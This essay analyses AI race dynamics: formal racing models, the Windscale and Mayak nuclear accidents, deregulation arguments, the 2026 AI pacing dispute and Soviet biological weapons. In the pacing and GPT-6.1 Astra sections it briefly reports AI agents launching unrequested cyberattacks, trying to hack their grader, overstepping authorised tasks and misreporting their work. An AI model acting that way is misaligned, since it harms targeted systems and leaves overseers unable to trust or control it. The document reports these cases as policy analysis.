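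With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.4. The laggard's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.36 if it stayed behind.

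A lead of 0.2 means that the laggard must give up 20 percentage points of safety to catch up. Nobody knows how to convert the American lead of roughly four to eight months into this unit, so the 80 percent is not a forecast. The formula is useful for showing that a bigger lead or less hostility lets the leader be more careful.

### What rivals know, and how many there are

The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners for winning the race. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams.

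| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead may gain nothing by cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Private knowledge is therefore more dangerous than public knowledge when all teams have low capability.

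Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the left-hand column, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent when no team knows any team's strength, including its own, and from 42 to 67 percent when every team's strength is public. The exception is when teams know only their own strength and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then unlikely to beat four others and has less reason to take risks. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are separate teams, a model with one American player probably understates the danger.

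The best score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that rule with a probability. A country whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the race's "decisiveness". With d = 0.2, the better country wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one.

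They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small gain in speed is then worth a large sacrifice of safety. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Rivals relax when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

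The historical evidence for this is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to one pound, and that American spending soared once physicists had narrowed the range. They read this as a rise in decisiveness. But a government would also spend more because it had learned that a bomb was possible, even if it thought a small lead would not decide the outcome.

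Public tests show that the two countries' released AI systems are fairly close in performance. Under this model, that closeness is dangerous if a small lead decides the race, but much less so if luck matters a lot.

### When safety work raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals who learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it. They can use the most powerful version they know how to build, use a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one example with enmity set at 0.3, both rivals avoid the most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make the whole race more dangerous, because both rivals would start using the most powerful version. Further reductions in risk would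 eventually make the race safer again.

The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would use the dangerous version anyway. It is therefore a poor argument against safety research in a fierce race, but a better argument against stopping that research halfway when relations are only tense.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to question the value of safety research in a race. Much of this research tests whether a system has become too dangerous to develop further, but a country committed to racing is unwilling to stop, so the result is of no use to it.

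Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie can be safer than a clear lead. When enmity is high, a fairly capable laggard with a real chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could do as well with a safer version. A laggard with no hope of winning gives up, while one that is only mildly hostile to the leader waits.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants did not play more safely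 at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to the experimenters' prediction, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Players did respond to their opponents. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if the other player had just done so, and less likely if they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, while the models are about shared disasters. The experiment gives some support to the idea that one player's risk-taking encourages the other's, and less to the idea that players who are behind take more risks.

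### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries suffer the shared harm even if the careful one wins, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* instead assumes that the risk of disaster depends on what the winner did, so the leading country may have reason to pause even while its rival races.

The model gives a safe win the value 1 and sets the cost of losing control, C, on the same scale. A racer runs a 15 percent risk of disaster and a pausing country runs none. If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

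C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, L is the chance of losing if both countries do the same thing, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (L = 0.5, W = 1, σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula for pausing while the rival races gives a second threshold of 8.9. Below 1.6 both countries race, above 8.9 both pause, and in between they are in a stag hunt.

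A country with a lead of 0.2 will pause alone once C passes about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Greater uncertainty makes it easier for equal rivals to pause, and doubling σ lowers their threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

These thresholds look low for a disaster that might kill everyone, but the model makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium would be. When both countries "pause" in the model, one of them still gets superintelligence, at no risk, whereas a real ban would postpone superintelligence for both, perhaps indefinitely. The 15 percent comes from surveys that asked researchers how likely very bad outcomes from AI were, not how much risk a racing government would run. With 5 percent instead, the threshold for equal rivals rises to about 2.9.

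*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are coming to see C as higher. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28-country Bletchley summit that November, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the White House's 2025 promise to win the race. The evidence shows that concern can spread quickly among governments, but not that it has kept growing.

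### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence should not want to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and want above all to survive.

The first reason is the risk of war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong motive to attack the project before it succeeds. China might hold back if it didn't understand the danger, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might try to hide the project, but its data centres and power use would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back because it expects to win the race, but then the race is close and leaves no time for safety. If China can steal the research, it may not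 need to attack, but the American lead disappears.

A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so only a very sudden leap in ability would give a decisive advantage, and that people are most likely to lose control during such a leap. Even if people kept control, the few in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

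They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". Their table gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The payoffs of 2 and 0 for when only one side races appear to be swapped, because as printed restraint would be best even against a racer, which contradicts the text. If they are switched, a country does better on average by holding back whenever it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This requires very little trust, but the numbers are only illustrative.

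The argument works against someone who expects superintelligence to bring swift and total dominance. It is weaker if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, because states would then have less reason to race or to attack. However, Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The weakest premise is that states want only security. If a government also values dominance for its own sake, it may prefer racing against a restrained rival to mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The White House's stated aim of "global dominance" in AI suggests this is a real possibility. The danger to democracy may also matter little to leaders who expect to control the system themselves, or to a ruling party whose country is not a democracy.

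Trust is the other difficulty. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cares only about survival would then build one, unless an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent. They think inspectors could achieve this because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since the most capable systems so far have been commercial products.

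### What the models leave out

All of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their countries' AI companies, although commercial rivalry drives much of the spending. A president who faces an election within four years may also choose differently from a country planning for decades. Payoff tables also leave out lobbying such as Strauss's, which considerably influenced Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb.

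The models are better at explaining why rivals cut corners than why they speed up. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. take each side's capability as given, and Stafford et al. fix the rate of progress. In the RAND and moratorium models, a country can choose between only two speeds. Richardson's equations describe growing effort, but the only danger they include is the rival's weapons. So none of these models shows how a government decides to spend ten times as much on a dangerous technology.

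Most of the models also end when one player wins. The Soviet Union kept working after Hiroshima, and a country that lost the race to superintelligence might do the same, creating a second risk of disaster. The players also have few moves besides racing and holding back. For example, they cannot sabotage each other's data centres, as in mutual assured AI malfunction, or cut off the supply of chips. *The IAEA Solution* adds another move by letting the leader share other discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to stay out of the most dangerous work.

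Finally, the players in these models usually agree about the risks. In the RAND model, both countries value winning equally and consider disaster equally bad. Real governments may differ widely on both, and each has to guess the other's view. Nobody has measured how hostile Washington and Beijing are to each other or how decisive an AI race would be, so an adviser can make either racing or restraint look rational by choosing suitable numbers.

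## What racing does to safety and regulation

In the autumn of 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union, and less than two weeks later a British reactor caught fire. Both sites made material for nuclear weapons, and their managers had been under pressure for years to make it quickly. The accidents are useful for checking formal models of racing, which predict that close rivals will sacrifice safety for speed.

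### The Windscale fire

Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research in 1946, so the British built their own bomb. They built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium. Each was a huge block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel, and fans cooled it by blowing air through the channels and out of a tall chimney. The American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, used water, but British engineers thought water cooling would need a more remote site. Air was simpler, though uranium and graphite can burn in it. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters to the chimneys when construction was well advanced, and sceptics called them Cockcroft's Follies.

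In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, hoped it would persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. He had little time, because pressure was growing for an international ban on tests. The bomb's designers wanted tritium, which a reactor can make from lithium. Windscale's managers therefore loaded the first reactor with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily, and ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. This changed which parts of the core became hottest, but nobody moved the thermometers to match.

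The staff knew that energy stored in the graphite was a serious danger. Neutrons knock graphite's carbon atoms out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as sudden heat. After this happened unexpectedly in 1952, the staff began heating the graphite periodically to release the energy gradually. Each release interrupted production, and by 1957 the managers were allowing more time between releases. The operators had no detailed manual for the procedure.

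On 8 October 1957, during one of these releases, the instruments seemed to show the core cooling too soon, so the operators heated it a second time. Two days later they looked into the channels and saw fuel glowing red. Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. On 11 October they extinguished it by using water, which they knew might cause an explosion, and shutting off the air. Neither reactor ran again. Cockcroft's filters caught much of the radioactive dust but little of the iodine, and the government banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later estimates of the fatal cancers range from about 30 to 100 or more, too few to detect among ordinary cases.

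William Penney, who was in charge of designing Britain's bombs, led the inquiry. Macmillan withheld Penney's full report, fearing that it would turn Congress against sharing secrets with Britain, and the public did not see it until 1988. The government still got what it had taken the risk for. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb on 8 November, four weeks after the fire, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs.

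It is unclear how much the deadline contributed to the fire. Britain had chosen air cooling years earlier, and the fire started during a procedure meant to make the reactor safer. Penney blamed the second heating and the poor instruments, and thought a can of uranium had burst first. Others have suspected a lithium cartridge, which would tie the fire directly to the hydrogen bomb. Either way, the hurry left the operators with a reactor they understood less well than before. Britain was rushing to impress an ally and to finish testing before a treaty stopped it, and the hurry had little to do with a Soviet lead.

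### Mayak

The Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, now called Mayak, started its first reactor in June 1948. By January 1949 corroded aluminium tubes were leaking water into the graphite, and the engineers had to empty the reactor to replace them. The safest course was to drop the fuel out of the bottom and discard it, but the country had no spare uranium. Workers instead pulled about 39,000 pieces of highly radioactive fuel out through the top, sorted them and put the good ones back. Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, joined in and received a large dose of radiation. The reactor was running again in about two months, and its plutonium went into the bomb that the Soviet Union tested that August.

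The chemical plant that extracted plutonium at the Soviet Mayak complex also produced large amounts of radioactive liquid. The American site at Hanford kept its most dangerous waste in underground tanks, so a safer method existed. Mayak poured nearly 3 million curies of waste, most of it in 1950 and 1951, into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. About 28,000 people lived along the most contaminated stretch, and researchers later found raised rates of leukaemia among those exposed. The authorities eventually moved some 7,500 of the residents without explaining why. Inside the chemical plant, average annual doses in the worst years were around 100 rem, twenty times today's American limit for a nuclear worker.

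The tank that exploded on 29 September 1957 held 70 to 80 tons of radioactive waste. Its cooling system had failed and nobody had repaired it. The blast spread about 2 million curies of radioactivity over a strip of land about 300 kilometres long, and more than 10,000 people lost their homes. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

The 1949 repair is a very clear case of trading safety for speed. Fear of the American bomb explains less of what followed. The plant kept dumping waste for years after the first Soviet test, and by 1957 its managers had had plenty of time to maintain the tanks. A government that used prisoners to build its factories and never had to answer to the villagers might have run the plant badly even without a rival.

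### The race as an argument against AI rules

Few safety laws apply to AI companies, so the race matters mainly as a reason not to pass them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk a regulator could address.

Politicians and companies both use the race as an argument for lighter regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That month the White House asked for advice on its AI action plan. In its March reply, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine" the outcome of a global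 competition. In the plan, published in July, the White House promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects all three premises he thinks the argument needs: that deregulation buys a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down substantially, and that the lead makes the country safer overall.

He disputes the first by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but a lead of four to eight months is also short, so his point still holds. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion would answer that a lead of a few months is enough if it comes at the right moment.

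His case against the second premise is weaker. He draws largely on research into environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and he credits those rules with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, which overstates their role. The effect on competitiveness depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at specific bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the biggest developers to publish certain documents about their models. Complying with rules like these costs a company very little compared with building a data centre. A rule that kept a finished model off the market for six months would be a much greater disadvantage.

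His third objection is the strongest. If a company skips its safeguards, the customers who benefit include hackers and people who want help with a biological weapon, and they can harm people whichever country is ahead.

### What the argument has changed

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He said this would protect American leadership. But his party had already promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, where it objected to "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as lost innovation, so he would probably have revoked the order without any talk of China.

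In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to keep America from losing the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, and California enacted SB 53 in September. On 11 December Trump cited the race again when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York enacted the RAISE Act later that month. Together with ordinary lobbying and a divided legislature, the race argument has kept Congress from passing a broad safety law, but it has not stopped states from regulating AI.

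Great-power competition has not always decided what the White House does. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). It also held up the release of Anthropic's Mythos. Both decisions show that the administration would accept some delay to reduce risk.

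Fear of China can also be used to argue for regulation. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and urged the government to act more decisively. Such action would restrict Nvidia, which has Chinese customers, much more than Anthropic.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Some people want to race for the sake of safety. Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend one of those years on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and still finish first. From that position, it could get other countries to accept an international safety regime.

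Hanford provides some support for this. During the war, its operators dissolved fuel soon after it left the reactor, when it was still full of radioactive iodine. Half of that iodine decays every eight days, so waiting an extra month removes more than 90 percent of it. After the war they let the fuel cool for longer, and the plant's iodine releases fell from more than half a million curies in 1945 to less than a fifth as much in 1946. Nobody else had a bomb yet, and the Americans used a little of their lead to reduce the harm to people downwind. But they already knew exactly what to do with the time and needed only a few weeks, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to align a superintelligence.

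Rendall and colleagues reply that racing for a lead creates three dangers. One is that the United States might lose, because a programme meant to secure American dominance might provoke a Chinese one that overtakes it.

The second risk is war. A race would push armies to automate their decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leave less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union already built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as "dead hand". Each side would also find it hard to judge the other's strength, so both might expect to win.

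The third danger, loss of control, has no counterpart in earlier arms races. Developers can build AGI faster by taking less care, and a race diverts time, money and staff from safety research. Racing also encourages secrecy, which prevents outsiders from pointing out mistakes, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction, warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

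They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. Like Katzke and Futerman, they object that China might attack first and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Even if China held back, Washington would still have to frighten Beijing into a safety regime or disarm it with tolerable losses. A lead helps safety only if the leader wants to use it for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to.

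This last objection is the hardest to answer. A country that has raced for years will have companies, officials and voters who care about being ahead, and they will be in charge when the time comes to slow down. But the objection is to racing, and Aschenbrenner is right about the lead itself. Because the United States is already ahead, it can be more cautious than if it were level with China, though how much more is still an open question.

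### The pacing dispute of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026. In 2023 he had thought that slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its successors, which had sharply sped up progress. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

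Amodei proposed three steps, during which training would continue but more slowly. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify those governments' compliance.

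Amodei argued that democracies acting without China could slow AI development only by the length of their lead, a limit that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. Beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thought that projects tied to the Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

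Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with the call to slow down, but Trump did not. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland the next day, he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, said that Altman and Amodei could slow down without new rules if they wanted to.

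Sacks's point holds only for each company's own models. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, and Amodei notes that some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult without the government's help. The Chinese government also reacted coldly. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complaining of "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition". The third step requires Beijing's cooperation, but an essay that described a Chinese lead as a grave danger was unlikely to please Beijing.

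Other critics challenged the claim about China itself. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, calls it "more asserted than demonstrated". A country might lead in models, drones, factories or electricity, and Amodei does not explain how a small lead in models becomes military domination. Amodei also seems to assume that AI will obey the Chinese government, even though he has just warned that it might escape human control. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's May paper, which argued that democracies must lead in AI.

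The criticism of the essay is fair. A better argument would have to specify the capability and the size of the gap, and show why the other side could not counter it. A system that could break into American weapons undetected would be a good candidate. Bauschard accepts that example, and agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. So he disagrees with Amodei mainly about how large a lead the United States needs.

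Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objects to Amodei as the person making the argument. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason for a government to set the limits, as Amodei also wanted, but it doesn't show that the risks are smaller than Amodei said.

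The bigger problem for Amodei's plan is that the American lead was only about four to eight months, while he thinks it could take an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability to greatly reduce the risk. By his own rule, democracies could not gain even one extra year without China's agreement, unless Chinese progress depends so heavily on American models that it would slow down too. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, starts from the observation that no other country can produce a frontier model.

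Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, focuses on what the United States could do by law. He wants to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because the company can set an example more effectively when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

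The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

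Delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that companies apply the waiting periods to every improvement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research at once and try hard to reach a deal with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

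### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two weeks after Trump's reply, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the task it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. This fault was close to persistence, a selling point that OpenAI had been trying to strengthen in its models.

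This is evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI had described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering and science, Anthropic was ahead commercially, and Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models only two months before. OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this weakened its position against competitors.

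The decision did less harm to OpenAI's business than it might seem, though, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for something better. The Hugging Face incident had also made another failure more damaging. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet Trump, when companies faced new pressure to answer for their models. At the end of September, the White House endorsed outside evaluators in its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses that term for AI of every kind. A company might choose differently if its model had taken a year to build and had no replacement.

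According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and has asked for common thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards before going further. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be.

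## The same fear in biotechnology

A company or country that holds back alone may lose ground to its competitors. The United States took that risk on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that it was giving up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Six of the scientists who advised on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had wanted the United States to renounce it in a similar way, but President Truman did not.

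### The treaty and Biopreparat

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and kept only defensive research, such as work on immunisation. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the Americans. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two countries removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons but provides no means of verification.

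At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. Together with the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, it ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven were factories kept ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed near.

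Western governments knew little about the programme until October 1989, when the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the United States and Britain pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, as many as fifteen times to close it. He knew about the programme but denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. Russia agreed to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

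### Why Moscow thought Washington was cheating

Many Soviet officials were sure that the Americans had a secret programme too. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a blog post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, attributes this to a failure of imagination, since the officials would have cheated and assumed that the Americans would too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove them wrong.

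From 1965 the FBI and the US Army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Soviet leaders approved their expansion about six months later.

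Historians have not settled how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it might have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a stronger claim from the same book, that the Soviet Union seems to have increased production of one weapon because it wrongly believed the Americans were making it. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and he found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers available to him.

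Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they leave out is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. But the Soviet Union had started its programme in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one. It kept the programme going for two decades after 1971, although its spies never found an American laboratory that was breaking the treaty. A small group of senior scientists, generals and weapons officials had an interest in continuing. The lie may well have made the programme bigger, but the Soviet Union would probably have had one anyway.

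The case weakens the hope that a rival will follow a good example. Sakharov thought that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb as a trick or as stupidity, and many of them did see Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick. That doesn't show that Nixon made a mistake, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union had no means of using its biological weapons against the American mainland. Western Europe and China were in more danger. A country can reasonably give up a weapon alone if it has another answer to the threat. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb made much the same argument.

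### The American commission's warning

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in 2021. Senator Todd Young chaired it, and its eleven members included Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier commission on AI. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, which the biotechnology commission published in April 2025, warned that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance", that the United States had three years to act, and that it might never recover if it fell behind. The commissioners wanted to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down", and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. They argued that this spending would avoid a later bill on the scale of the $52 billion chip subsidies of 2022.

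Their report opens with an imaginary crisis over Taiwan in which China cuts off America's supply of a cancer cure. They cite trade and science data as evidence. Chinese companies launched 3 percent of the world's clinical trials in 2013 and 28 percent in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, China's share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, rose from 13 to 60 percent, while the American share fell from 45 to 7 percent. In a 2024 survey, 79 percent of American drug companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing. The largest contractor, WuXi AppTec, had 38,000 employees.

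The figures are good evidence that China has caught up in several areas, but not that the United States could never recover, since China itself rose from almost nothing in about ten years. Some of the figures also exaggerate China's progress. The commissioners write that Chinese biotechnology companies grew a hundredfold in market value, to $300 billion, but the period they chose ends in 2021, near the peak of a worldwide boom in biotechnology shares. They also acknowledge that the United States has more biotechnology companies and patents than any other country.

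Washington did not respond to the warning as if it believed it had three years to win a race. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commissioners finished their work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars of biomedical research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs.

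### BIOSECURE and later restrictions

Congress has done more to restrict Chinese companies. The BIOSECURE Act, a 2024 bill, named five of them, including WuXi AppTec and the gene-sequencing company BGI, but did not pass. Trump signed a revised version on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that federal agencies may not sign a contract with anyone who would fulfil it using equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) notes that the final law names no companies. One way for a company to qualify as a company of concern is to work in biotechnology and be on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies.

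The law will take effect slowly. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), the White House budget office has a year to publish its first list of companies and another 180 days to issue guidance. Officials then have a year to rewrite the procurement rules, and the ban starts at least 60 days after that. If officials use all the time allowed, the ban will begin in August 2028, several months after the commission's three years run out.

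The Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, and the company sued three days later. A federal judge blocked the listing in August, and the Pentagon removed the company in November, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). Despite years of debate in Congress, WuXi AppTec's revenue from American customers rose 34 percent in 2025, to about $4.6 billion, or 72 percent of its total revenue.

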